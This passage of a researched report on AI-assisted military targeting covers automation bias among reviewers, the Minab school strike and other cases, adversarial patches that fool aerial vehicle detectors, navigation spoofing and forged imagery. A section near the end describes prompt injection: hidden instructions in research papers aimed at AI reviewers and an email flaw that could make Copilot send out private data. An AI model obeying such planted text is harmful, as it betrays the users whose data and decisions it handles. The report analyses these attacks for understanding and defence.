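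Developers often propose having software explain its answer or display its confidence so that the reviewer knows when to be careful. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. People do notice such signals. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing. But the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the label, so paying attention to it didn't make them more accurate. Relying on a displayed confidence score won't help either if the score is badly calibrated, as it may be in new terrain. According to Kahn and colleagues, simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, while designs that make users verify the output themselves work best.

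Planted test cases have better support. Airports in many countries already use them. Software inserts a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, tells the screener it was planted once they have spotted it, and keeps a score. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted cases also make people better at searching, in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one of their experiments, 32 students searched for a T or an O among Ls and Qs, with each target appearing in about one display in ten. When the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays that always held a target, and showed the answer afterwards, the students' detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. Eye tracking showed that they were more likely to look at the target at all.

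When every planted display held the same target letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Planting familiar launchers may therefore not help an agency's analysts spot a new type of launcher or an unfamiliar kind of decoy. Earlier studies of bursts of frequent targets found that false alarms increased, though Becker and colleagues did not find this.

Planting errors also lets an agency measure m. If it plants 50 real machine errors in an analyst's queue and the analyst misses five, the estimate of m is 10 per cent, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21 per cent. That is imprecise, but much better than an assumption. The agency would have to remove every planted item before it reached a commander's map.

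Analysts could also judge each image before seeing the software's answer. This should weaken automation bias, because they would have a view of their own to defend. Horowitz and Kahn's study can't confirm this, since every participant judged first and no comparison group saw the advice at the start. It does show that judging first doesn't fully prevent the bias, because some cadets still abandoned correct answers for wrong advice. The method also takes a lot of analysts' time. If the software is meant to spare people from opening most images, they can't judge them all first. An agency could use the method for a sample of images, or for every target that someone proposes to strike.

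The evidence on adding a second reviewer is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which two searchers reduced the problem of rare targets and another in which they didn't. A second reviewer helps less when some errors are impossible to see in the image. If two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 errors independently, together they miss about nine. But if 20 of the 100 errors can't be seen and each reviewer independently misses ten of the other 80, each still misses 30, and together they miss about 21. The second reviewer may also defer to the first, or may check only the format, as the Air Force's two-person review allows. To catch the 20 unseeable errors, the second reviewer would need another source, such as a radar image or a recent report from someone on the ground.

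## What have real strikes shown about human review?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The strike has become the main test case for AI-assisted targeting. Experiments on reviewers measure how often people miss something on the screen, but in this strike the staff may not have had a current picture on the screen at all.

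The Pentagon has investigated the strike but hasn't published its report. The fullest account comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies mainly on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon inquiry and said they were limited in what they could share. Outsiders can't check their account against the report until it is published.

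### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stands on land that once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images show new walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

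In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report from June that the Los Angeles Times also carried. The analyst wrote a remark in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

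That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late. A human reviewer caught the error almost seven years before the strike, but the correction never reached the record that planners used.

Targeting staff also used satellite imagery that was seven years old and didn't show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But an image from 2019 should have shown the painted walls and pitch that a commercial satellite photographed in 2018. Perhaps the image was older or less sharp than reported, or someone saw the pitch and didn't think about what it meant. A newer image would have fixed the problem with the imagery, but not necessarily a reviewer's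 failure to interpret it.

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had loaded the school site into Maven under its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

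Several people could still have stopped the strike, because a target normally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders said that reviewers would have looked over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen an anomaly, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. But a reviewer who had only the outdated record had little reason to suspect a problem and ask for that comparison.

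American doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called skipping this step on the first day of a campaign unthinkable, according to The Decoder, but it remains unclear whether anyone did the vetting.

### The missing civilian-harm review

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up dedicated teams of specialists at the Pentagon to map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who might be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. The programme employed about 200 people, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

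Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of it. Bloomberg's sources say he cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that the team at Central Command, which carried out the attack, went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because they were short of staff and partly because of a decision to keep them out of planning.

Their review had become routine, although it wasn't compulsory. It seems fairly likely that it would have caught the mistake, though nobody can be sure. A team mapping civilian life around a naval base would look for schools, and according to Albergotti, Reuters found this one in a scan of Iranian business listings.

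### Who was supposed to notice stale data?

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for the data. They added that users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it.

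Palantir's account of its contract and the officials' account of the staff could both be true. Some of the staff seem to have relied on a check that didn't exist, whereas people in the experiments on automation bias accepted a wrong output.

After the strike, Palantir built something similar into Maven, according to one person familiar with the matter. The person said Maven can now "re-review" the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person also said this had already caught some anomalies, but gave no number, and there is no public figure for how many bad records get through.

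The feature might have detected the mismatch between the site's classification and the 2018 image. It could have found the analyst's note only if somebody had connected the tool that held it. The feature also gives staff more reason to expect Maven to catch mistakes, which could make them less likely to look for those it misses.

### Was it human error?

In March, before details of the inquiry emerged, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people were to blame, not AI. They said analysts had missed changes in the imagery and had either missed public information about the school or failed to record it. This was never an official finding. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career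 field for which he could barely find recruits by 2017.

The officials in Bloomberg's later investigation mostly add to that explanation rather than contradict it. They list overreliance on AI alongside old data, haste and staff cuts, and say that no single decision caused the strike. Some retellings go further than the officials did. NDTV, for example, attributes the whole tragedy to overreliance on AI.

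No public evidence shows that software chose the school on its own. Maven included it among the recommended targets based on a record that people had written and failed to correct. David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon hasn't confirmed this.

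There is no evidence of adversarial interference either. Nobody has reported that Iran disguised the school, faked a signal or altered a file, and the school operated openly. Both the software and the people missed a false entry in a reference database, and they could presumably also miss one that an enemy had planted.

### The UN finding and the unreleased report

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had broken its duty to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

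"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report isn't binding. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

The Pentagon's investigators submitted their own report in April. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The investigation was still officially open. By early December, after the elections, the Pentagon still hadn't released the report. The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion,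 but this would have little effect if the Pentagon can keep calling the investigation unfinished.

### Barisha and Somalia

Minab was a fixed site that analysts had years to study. The target in the Syrian village of Barisha was a moving vehicle, which Maven picked out after people had missed it during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi reports that most of the surveillance was on al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away.

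Maven detected the vehicle when people had missed it. But because they had missed it, probably nobody had watched it long enough to know where it had come from or who was inside. The ground commander could decide whether to attack, but the detection did little to help him tell fighters from farm workers. The military rejects the survivor's claim that the men were civilians, so whether the review failed is also disputed.

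Judging whether Maven made such mistakes more or less common requires looking at more than one strike. In a study for Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian casualties, Shabibi examined American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Developers had trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after the software arrived, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced it.

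Maven's effect is hard to isolate in a before-and-after comparison because other things also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If every strike had carried the same risk to civilians, total harm would have been 80 per cent higher in 2019 than in 2017 even if the software had no effect.

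Measuring harm per strike removes that problem but leaves others. Looser rules can change which targets crews attack, and journalists and rights groups may have become better at finding deaths.

The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so a study also has to treat all the later strikes alike. If Maven supported a fifth of them and halved the civilian harm in those it supported, average harm per strike would fall by only 10 per cent, assuming the strikes were otherwise similar. A drop of that size would be easy to miss in such a small number of strikes. According to Airwars, the US military first publicly confirmed Maven's part in particular strikes in February 2024, after attacking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

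### Lavender

People who reviewed each target from Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, reportedly said they barely looked. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It worked mainly from surveillance data, not imagery.

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army had approved its use after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90 per cent of the time. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

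If the 90 per cent accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people weren't militants. Confirming that the target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would catch almost none of the other errors that Abraham's sources described, such as marking police officers, militants' relatives and men who shared a militant's name.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because officers under pressure can skip an examination that the rules require. But neither the officers nor the military has published records of the reviews, so outsiders can't tell how often officers skipped them.

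### The Patriot shootdowns

The 2003 invasion of Iraq left a better public record, partly because Britain published the findings of its inquiry. On 23 March an American Patriot battery, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile heading towards the battery.

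The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was missing some of its communications equipment, which limited the information it could get from other units. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Ten days later another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

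The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with up to 60 Patriot units. With so many friendly aircraft in view and so few Iraqi missiles, such errors were bound to happen eventually, even if the system very rarely misclassified an aircraft.

### Where the checks were

| Case | Who could have stopped the attack | Why the check failed |
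|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | Analysts, lawyers, commanders and civilian-harm staff | An analyst's correction never reached the target database, and civilian-harm staff took no part |
| Barisha, 2019 | The ground commander | The detection showed a vehicle but not who was in it; the military denies that there was an error |
| Lavender, from 2023 | The officer authorising each strike | Officers describe a 20-second check of the target's sex; the Israeli military denies this |
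| Patriot (Tornado), 2003 | The battery's crew | The crew had a minute, little outside information and training that told them to trust the system |

In each case someone could have refused, so another approval wouldn't obviously have helped. More time might have saved the Tornado, but the school was hit even though there had been years to check its record. The reviewers mostly lacked information that didn't come from the system or record they were supposed to be checking. The Patriot crew needed to hear from someone who could see that the jet was friendly, and the planners of the Minab strike needed a recent picture or a list of local schools.

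### Does faster analysis save civilians?

The military wants speed partly to win. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps his staff process vast amounts of information while people still decide what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Supporters argue that speed also protects civilians. They say software that gathers a target's whole file in seconds leaves people more time to read it, and could detect a school on a public map or a family walking towards a target after a commander has approved the strike.

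People make serious mistakes without help from AI. Before the 2021 Kabul strike, the US military watched an aid worker's car by drone for about eight hours and mistook him for an Islamic State bomber. An Air Force investigation attributed the mistake to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. In 2022 the research institute CNA proposed software that would warn crews when civilians enter a target area, or when analysts may have confused one vehicle with another. The proposals were sensible, but CNA hadn't tested them in combat.

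There is little evidence that faster analysis has prevented harm in a war. The claim that Maven's new feature catches anomalies comes from one unnamed person, who didn't say whether any anomaly involved a civilian site. The Somalia study found no reduction in harm, though it probably couldn't have detected a modest one. Outsiders would also struggle to see a real benefit, because a cancelled strike leaves no damage to investigate. The Pentagon could publish how many strikes it cancelled after a software warning, without naming the targets.

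Maven saved time at Minab, but nobody seems to have used that time to check the site. If reviewers had taken 12 minutes over each of 1,000 first-day targets, enough to open a recent image and search for the address, the work would have taken 200 hours, or one eight-hour day for 25 people. According to NDTV, Laurie Blank, a Pentagon lawyer under Biden, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets isn't like responding to an attack without time to plan. The United States chose when to start this war and could have waited another day to allow for these checks.

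## How can an adversary falsify what the sensors and software see?

As far as anyone has reported, American planners mistook the school at Minab for a military site without Iran doing anything to mislead them. An enemy can cause such mistakes deliberately in several ways, and some of the best-documented methods predate computers.

### Decoys, tyres and striped trucks

A decoy puts something false in front of the sensor, while camouflage hides or alters something real. Decoys therefore lower a detector's precision, and camouflage lowers its recall. If an army parks 40 convincing dummy launchers among 20 real ones, a detector that reports everything shaped like a launcher will be right one time in three, and an analyst looking at the same pictures will do no better.

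In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, and that Russian drones had spotted them and passed on their positions. Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in claiming success, said the copies drew at least ten cruise missiles within weeks. A wooden launcher gives off no engine heat and returns a weak radar echo, so a decoy that must also fool thermal and radar sensors costs more to build.

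Satellite images from August 2023 showed tyres laid across the wings and fuselages of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared signature, or confuse cruise missiles that compare the view from their camera with a stored picture of the target. Other observers thought the tyres were shields, according to Business Insider.

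A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took her remark as official confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse missile seekers. But Moore was giving an example in a discussion of AI, and she cited no failure rate and no missile that had missed, so her remark is better evidence about recognition software than about missiles. Videos of Ukraine's drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025 showed drones reaching bombers that still had tyres on their wings. People steered those drones for at least part of the flight, so the raid didn't settle whether tyres confuse missile seekers either.

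In late May 2026, photographs began to appear of Russian supply trucks with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls painted over their dark green bodies and wheels. A Russian military blogger said the stripes were meant to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Todd Humphreys, an engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), says the paint deliberately creates a distribution shift. He expects any one design to work only briefly, because Ukraine can retrain its models on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. Russia can then change the paint.

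Newdick (2026) points out in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that the stripes also make a truck far more conspicuous to people, and that a drone could be trained to look for them because nothing else on the battlefield looks similar. Infrared cameras may not register the stripes at all. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature. Nobody has published loss rates for striped and plain trucks, so it is unclear whether the paint works.

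A person who opened the image would notice a zebra-striped truck at once. But if software sorts the images first and files this one as empty, the adversary needs to fool only the software.

### How a small change can mislead a model

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or arranged so that a model misreads it. It can be much subtler than stripes on a truck, which anyone can see, and a person may notice nothing odd in the picture.

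An attacker who can edit the image file tries to solve this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Here x is the original image, f the model, y the correct answer and δ (delta) the change to the image. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε (epsilon) limits how much any pixel's value can change. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, hardly anyone would notice the difference.

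Changes this small can work because a model combines evidence from many pixels. A very simple model might only add up weighted pixel values in a tile 512 pixels on a side. Suppose that raising a pixel by one level moves the total by 0.00001, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. Random changes of two levels mostly cancel out, moving the total by about 0.01. But an attacker who knows the weights can shift all 262,144 pixels by two levels in the harmful direction, which moves the total by 5.2. With the usual conversion of totals into scores, that can lower a confidence score from 0.93 to 0.07. Real detectors are far more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way.

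Somebody painting a truck can't adjust every pixel of the photograph. A patch attack instead allows any change inside a small area and none outside it, and the pattern has to keep working as the camera moves. The attacker looks for the pattern p that gives the lowest score on average:

minimise E[s(x, p, t)] over all patterns p,

where s is the detector's score for the vehicle and E is the average over many pictures x and many random variations t in size, rotation and brightness.

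### Why an attack can work on another model

Attackers seldom have a copy of the enemy's model. But models trained for the same task on similar images tend to rely on similar features, so an attacker can train a substitute and develop an attack against it that may also work on the enemy's model.

In the simple example, suppose a second model's weights have the same sign as the first's for 60 per cent of the pixels. The attacker's changes then lower the second model's total at those pixels and raise it at the rest, for a net fall of about 1. That is still roughly 100 times the effect of random changes, but it lowers the score only from 0.93 to 0.82. The attacker would need larger changes or a substitute model closer to the target.

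Experiments have given mixed results on how well an attack made for one detection model transfers to another. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) claims that patterns placed around an object, without covering it, transfer well between aerial detectors. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) found much weaker transfer between two models that share part of their design. In simulation, a decal made for one model caused it to lose vehicles 15 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal of the same size did, but the difference was 3 points on the other model.

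An agency that adapts a freely available model is easier to attack, because the attacker can start from the same model. Keeping the adapted model secret helps, but attacks developed on the public one may still work against it.

### From the screen to the car roof

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, June 2026) compared patches on a screen with printed ones. Woo and Lee attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, after retraining it on overhead pictures of cars. They had full access to the model.

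They digitally pasted patches into photographs of a side street taken from about 40 metres up. The detector's average precision, which measures how well it finds cars on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 56 to 6 with a patch on the roof and to 7 with strips on the ground around the car. A random pattern on the roof alone lowered it to 20, so simply covering the roof accounted for nearly three quarters of the drop caused by the roof patch.

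The printed results cover three cars, in sun and shade, filmed from about 40 metres above the side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. Most of the cars were parked, although some street footage shows them moving. In the street, the roof patch left a car with 20 to 34 per cent of its normal score. On the screen, the ground strips lowered scores more than the roof patch did, but outdoors they left cars with 43 and 75 per cent. Woo and Lee think the roof patch held up better because it moves with the car and stays visible, while ground strips are easy to misplace or obscure. In the car park, the roof patch left between 21 and 75 per cent of the normal score, depending on the car and the light.

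These outdoor scores appear to be repeated from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The scores and the number of video frames match, and Woo and Lee cite that paper beside their results. A reader who counts the two papers as separate confirmations is misled by what the US Air Force calls circular reporting. Du and colleagues also put only optimised patches on the cars, with no printed random pattern for comparison, so their outdoor test can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the roof.

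Lowering a car's score hides the car only if the score drops below the detection threshold. In one of Du and colleagues' pictures, the scores of two cars fell from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40. The software would miss both cars at a threshold of 0.5 but still detect them at 0.3.

### What height and angle do to a printed pattern

Sixty metres is low for a military drone. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested printed patches, designed to fool detection software, mostly from 400 feet, or about 120 metres. The team, most of them at RAND, had a drone film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, with and without the patches. They ran four versions of a common detector on the footage and called the printed attacks "entirely ineffective". Bright sun, dust and trees distorted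 the patches, although they also made the Jeep harder to recognise. The team warns that they tested only some of the possible conditions and judged some results by eye.

Shrestha and colleagues used simulation to measure the effect of geometry more systematically. They put a two-metre decal on simulated vehicles to attack a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects.

| Camera angle from straight down | Attacks that succeeded | Camera height, looking almost straight down | Attacks that succeeded |
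|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 29% | 19–30 m | 69% |
| 20–30° | 17% | 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50° | 4% | 40–50 m | 7% |
| 60–70° | 0% | 50–63 m | 4% |

Height matters because each pixel covers more ground from higher up, blending the pattern's fine detail into an average colour. Du and colleagues' roof patch measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, it would cover about 11 pixels, leaving very little room for a pattern. Angle matters because a flat roof seen from 60 degrees off vertical looks half as deep, and more of the vehicle's side comes into view. Light changes the colours the camera records, and glare can wash them out, but in this simulation the time of day made less difference than height or angle.

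Ordinary detectors that draw boxes around objects were harder to fool. Against four of them, the adversarial decals were at most 2.6 percentage points more effective than plain decals of the same size.

The researchers then printed a decal, stuck it on two die-cast model cars and photographed them from distances that imitated a low-flying drone. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the decal never hid the car. This doesn't rule out that the decal sometimes works, because the simulation had predicted success only about 12 per cent of the time. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would happen about 7 per cent of the time, assuming the tests are independent. Shrestha and colleagues therefore claim only that the true success rate is probably below 13 per cent.

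A printed pattern is weak largely because it has to work on every vehicle in every picture. When Shrestha and colleagues made a separate printable pattern for each of 24 simulated frames, all 24 attacks succeeded, while the all-purpose decal succeeded on ten of the same frames. An attacker who can edit a stored image knows exactly which picture to attack, and so has a large advantage over one who paints a truck.

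Hartnett and colleagues doubt that such an intruder would bother with subtle changes, since anyone with access to the network could do more damage in other ways. They allow one realistic exception, where one organisation collects the images, another analyses them, and the attacker sits between the two. NGA's purchases of commercial imagery divide the work this way, although nothing public suggests that anyone has exploited the arrangement.

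### False positions at sea

Satellite-navigation signals are very faint when they reach the ground, which makes them easy to jam or spoof. A ship's transponder normally broadcasts the position calculated by the ship's receiver, so someone who spoofs that receiver can make the ship report a false position even if the crew is honest.

The war with Iran has produced an unusual number of measurements of interference with ships' reported positions. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reported that the ship-tracking company Starboard counted at least 1,000 affected civilian ships in March 2026, some with tracks that ran in straight lines across land. Pole Star Global's *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield* reported implausible positions for 231 of 3,396 ships, including a tanker apparently travelling at 102 knots. The National's *Ship captains told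 to refresh navigation skills* (2026) reported that an expert told a British parliamentary hearing that, by June, interference was affecting 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz.

Some of the false tracks looked like real voyages. On 10 March, ships appeared to move in lines for dozens of miles from the coast of the United Arab Emirates towards the Strait of Hormuz, but they weren't following those routes. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking service MarineTraffic exposed the false tracks by comparing them with the headings the ships were reporting. An analyst who saw only the positions could have concluded that traffic through the strait was recovering.

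Windward, an Israeli maritime intelligence company, has tried to measure that error. It concluded that 393 of the 642 passages through the strait recorded by ship-tracking data in August never happened, according to PortNews' *Windward flags 1.24m false ship-to-ship meetings in bunker compliance warning* (2026). In the second quarter, false positions also created 1.24 million apparent meetings between ships, or about 13,600 a day. Analysts look for such meetings to catch tankers passing sanctioned oil to one another, and the false ones could easily hide the real ones. Windward sells a service that filters out these errors, so an independent check of its figures would be useful.

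Official counts also depend on transponders. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British office that relays warnings to merchant ships, reports 39 full transits in the week ending 7 August, about 4 per cent of the pre-war average. It notes that the strait figures come from transponder data alone. False positions can inflate such a count, and ships that switch off their transponders reduce it.

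Crews can also lie about a ship's registration. UKMTO's list for that week marks four of the 18 outbound ships as falsely flagged. Windward found 275 tankers claiming registration in fraudulent registries during the second quarter. These ships may well be where their crews say they are, but the crews misstate who is responsible for them.

It isn't certain that anyone meant to deceive ship trackers. The National describes Iran as the main source of the interference, but Starboard's analysts told The Insider that the Emirates and Qatar might also be responsible. Coastal states have good reason to disrupt satellite-guided weapons, and the false ship tracks may be a side effect.

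Armed forces are exposed too, and drones that map real targets in the wrong place are only part of the risk. Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on satellites.

### Deceiving a radar

Radar measures distance by timing an echo, and an adversary can falsify that echo in several ways. A noise jammer hides it. A repeater records the radar pulse and sends back a copy slightly late, and each microsecond of delay makes the object seem 150 metres farther away. The simplest device is a corner reflector, a set of metal plates at right angles that sends the pulse straight back to its source. A reflector small enough to carry can look as bright on radar as a large vehicle.

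In August 2022 Britain's Ministry of Defence said Russian forces had very probably placed radar reflectors in the river beside the damaged Antonivskyi bridge at Kherson, to hide it from synthetic aperture radar and perhaps from missiles. Ukrainian rockets kept hitting the bridge that month, but the hits don't show whether the reflectors spoiled the radar images, because the rockets used satellite navigation and motion sensors to steer towards the bridge's known coordinates.

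Evidence from 2026 is weaker. According to Schuler, the European Union's maritime security centre said in March that interference near Hormuz had affected radar as well as navigation. The centre did not give the number of cases, and noise could explain the problem just as well as false echoes.

### Fabricated satellite images

A forger can fabricate an image, alter a real one, or give a real one a false date, which takes the least skill. After a missile destroyed the airliner MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers in the area around that day. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with commercial images and concluded that they were taken weeks earlier than the ministry claimed.

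Old satellite images presented as new still deceive the public. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a satellite image circulated online as proof that Pakistan had hit an Indian fighter at Adampur air base. The imagery analyst Damien Symon identified it as an older picture of a different aircraft undergoing maintenance. AI can also generate false terrain. In 2021, researchers led by Bo Zhao at the University of Washington used it to redraw part of Tacoma to look like Beijing, and image generators have improved a great deal since.

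All of these pictures were published to persuade readers or to demonstrate a technique. To mislead a military's analysts, a forger would have to get a picture into a satellite company's delivery system or a government archive, or rely on an analyst to copy it from the internet. Public evidence of a forged image reaching a target file is hard to find. The old image of Minab shows that a genuine but outdated picture can do similar harm.

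### Text planted for a language model

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is meant to analyse as the same kind of text, and it can mistake one for the other. Someone who expects a model to read a document can therefore hide an instruction in it, for example in white letters on a white page. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers that told AI reviewers to judge the papers favourably. An armed group that expects an enemy's software to summarise its leaflets or messages could plausibly try the same thing.

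Planted text can also make a model take actions. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A single email could have made Copilot send private data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Sensor data can include text that people typed. Near Hormuz, crews entered messages such as "China Owner and All Crew" in the destination field of their transponders. Pole Star Global interprets these messages as pleas to attackers. Any software that reads the field receives whatever the crew typed. The field holds only 20 characters, which leaves little room for an instruction, but a captured document or web page has plenty. There is no public case of planted text changing a military system's output.

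### Which methods have armies used?

The table ranks the methods by the public evidence for their use in war, from the strongest to the weakest.

| Method | Evidence from war | Missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|
| False navigation and transponder signals | Measurements of hundreds of ships a day near Hormuz in 2026 | Whether the false tracks misled any military |
| Decoys and camouflage | Photographs, satellite images and officials' accounts from Ukraine | How often they defeat software |
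| Radar deception | Reflectors at Kherson in 2022 | Their effect on radar images |
| Fabricated or misdated satellite images | Propaganda from several conflicts | A forgery inside a military's own analysis |
| Text planted for language models | None; real use in research papers and a demonstrated flaw in office software | Any attempt against a military |
| Optimised patches and pixel changes | None; simulations and small outdoor tests | Any confirmed use or success in war |

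This order reflects both what armies do and what outsiders can observe. Outsiders can see a striped truck in photographs, but a successful attack on a classified model might leave no public trace. The effort required probably explains some of the order too. Hartnett and colleagues argue that a printed patch is worth the effort only if it works better than simpler camouflage or decoys, and nobody has shown that it does from the heights at which most military drones fly.

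The striped Russian trucks could change the ranking. Russia has captured Ukrainian drones, and engineers who recovered a working model from one could test paint designs against it, turning ordinary camouflage into an optimised attack. The photographs published so far show the stripes but not whether they were designed this way.

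## Can software recognise a manipulated input?

Analysts never open most pictures, so armed forces need software that can deal with manipulation on its own. The software can raise an alarm so that a person looks at the image, or it can give the right answer despite the manipulation, but then nobody learns that an enemy tried anything. Researchers call a program that flags manipulated images a "detector", but "alarm" is less confusing because "detector" can also mean an object detector.

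### Testing whether an image is unusual

The simplest alarms check whether an image resembles ordinary ones. A developer takes thousands of ordinary images and measures some property of each, such as how much fine detail it contains or what values it produces inside the model. The developer then sets limits that include most of those images, such as 99 per cent, and the alarm flags any image outside those limits. Some developers instead train a second model to separate ordinary images from attacked ones, and it learns which properties matter.

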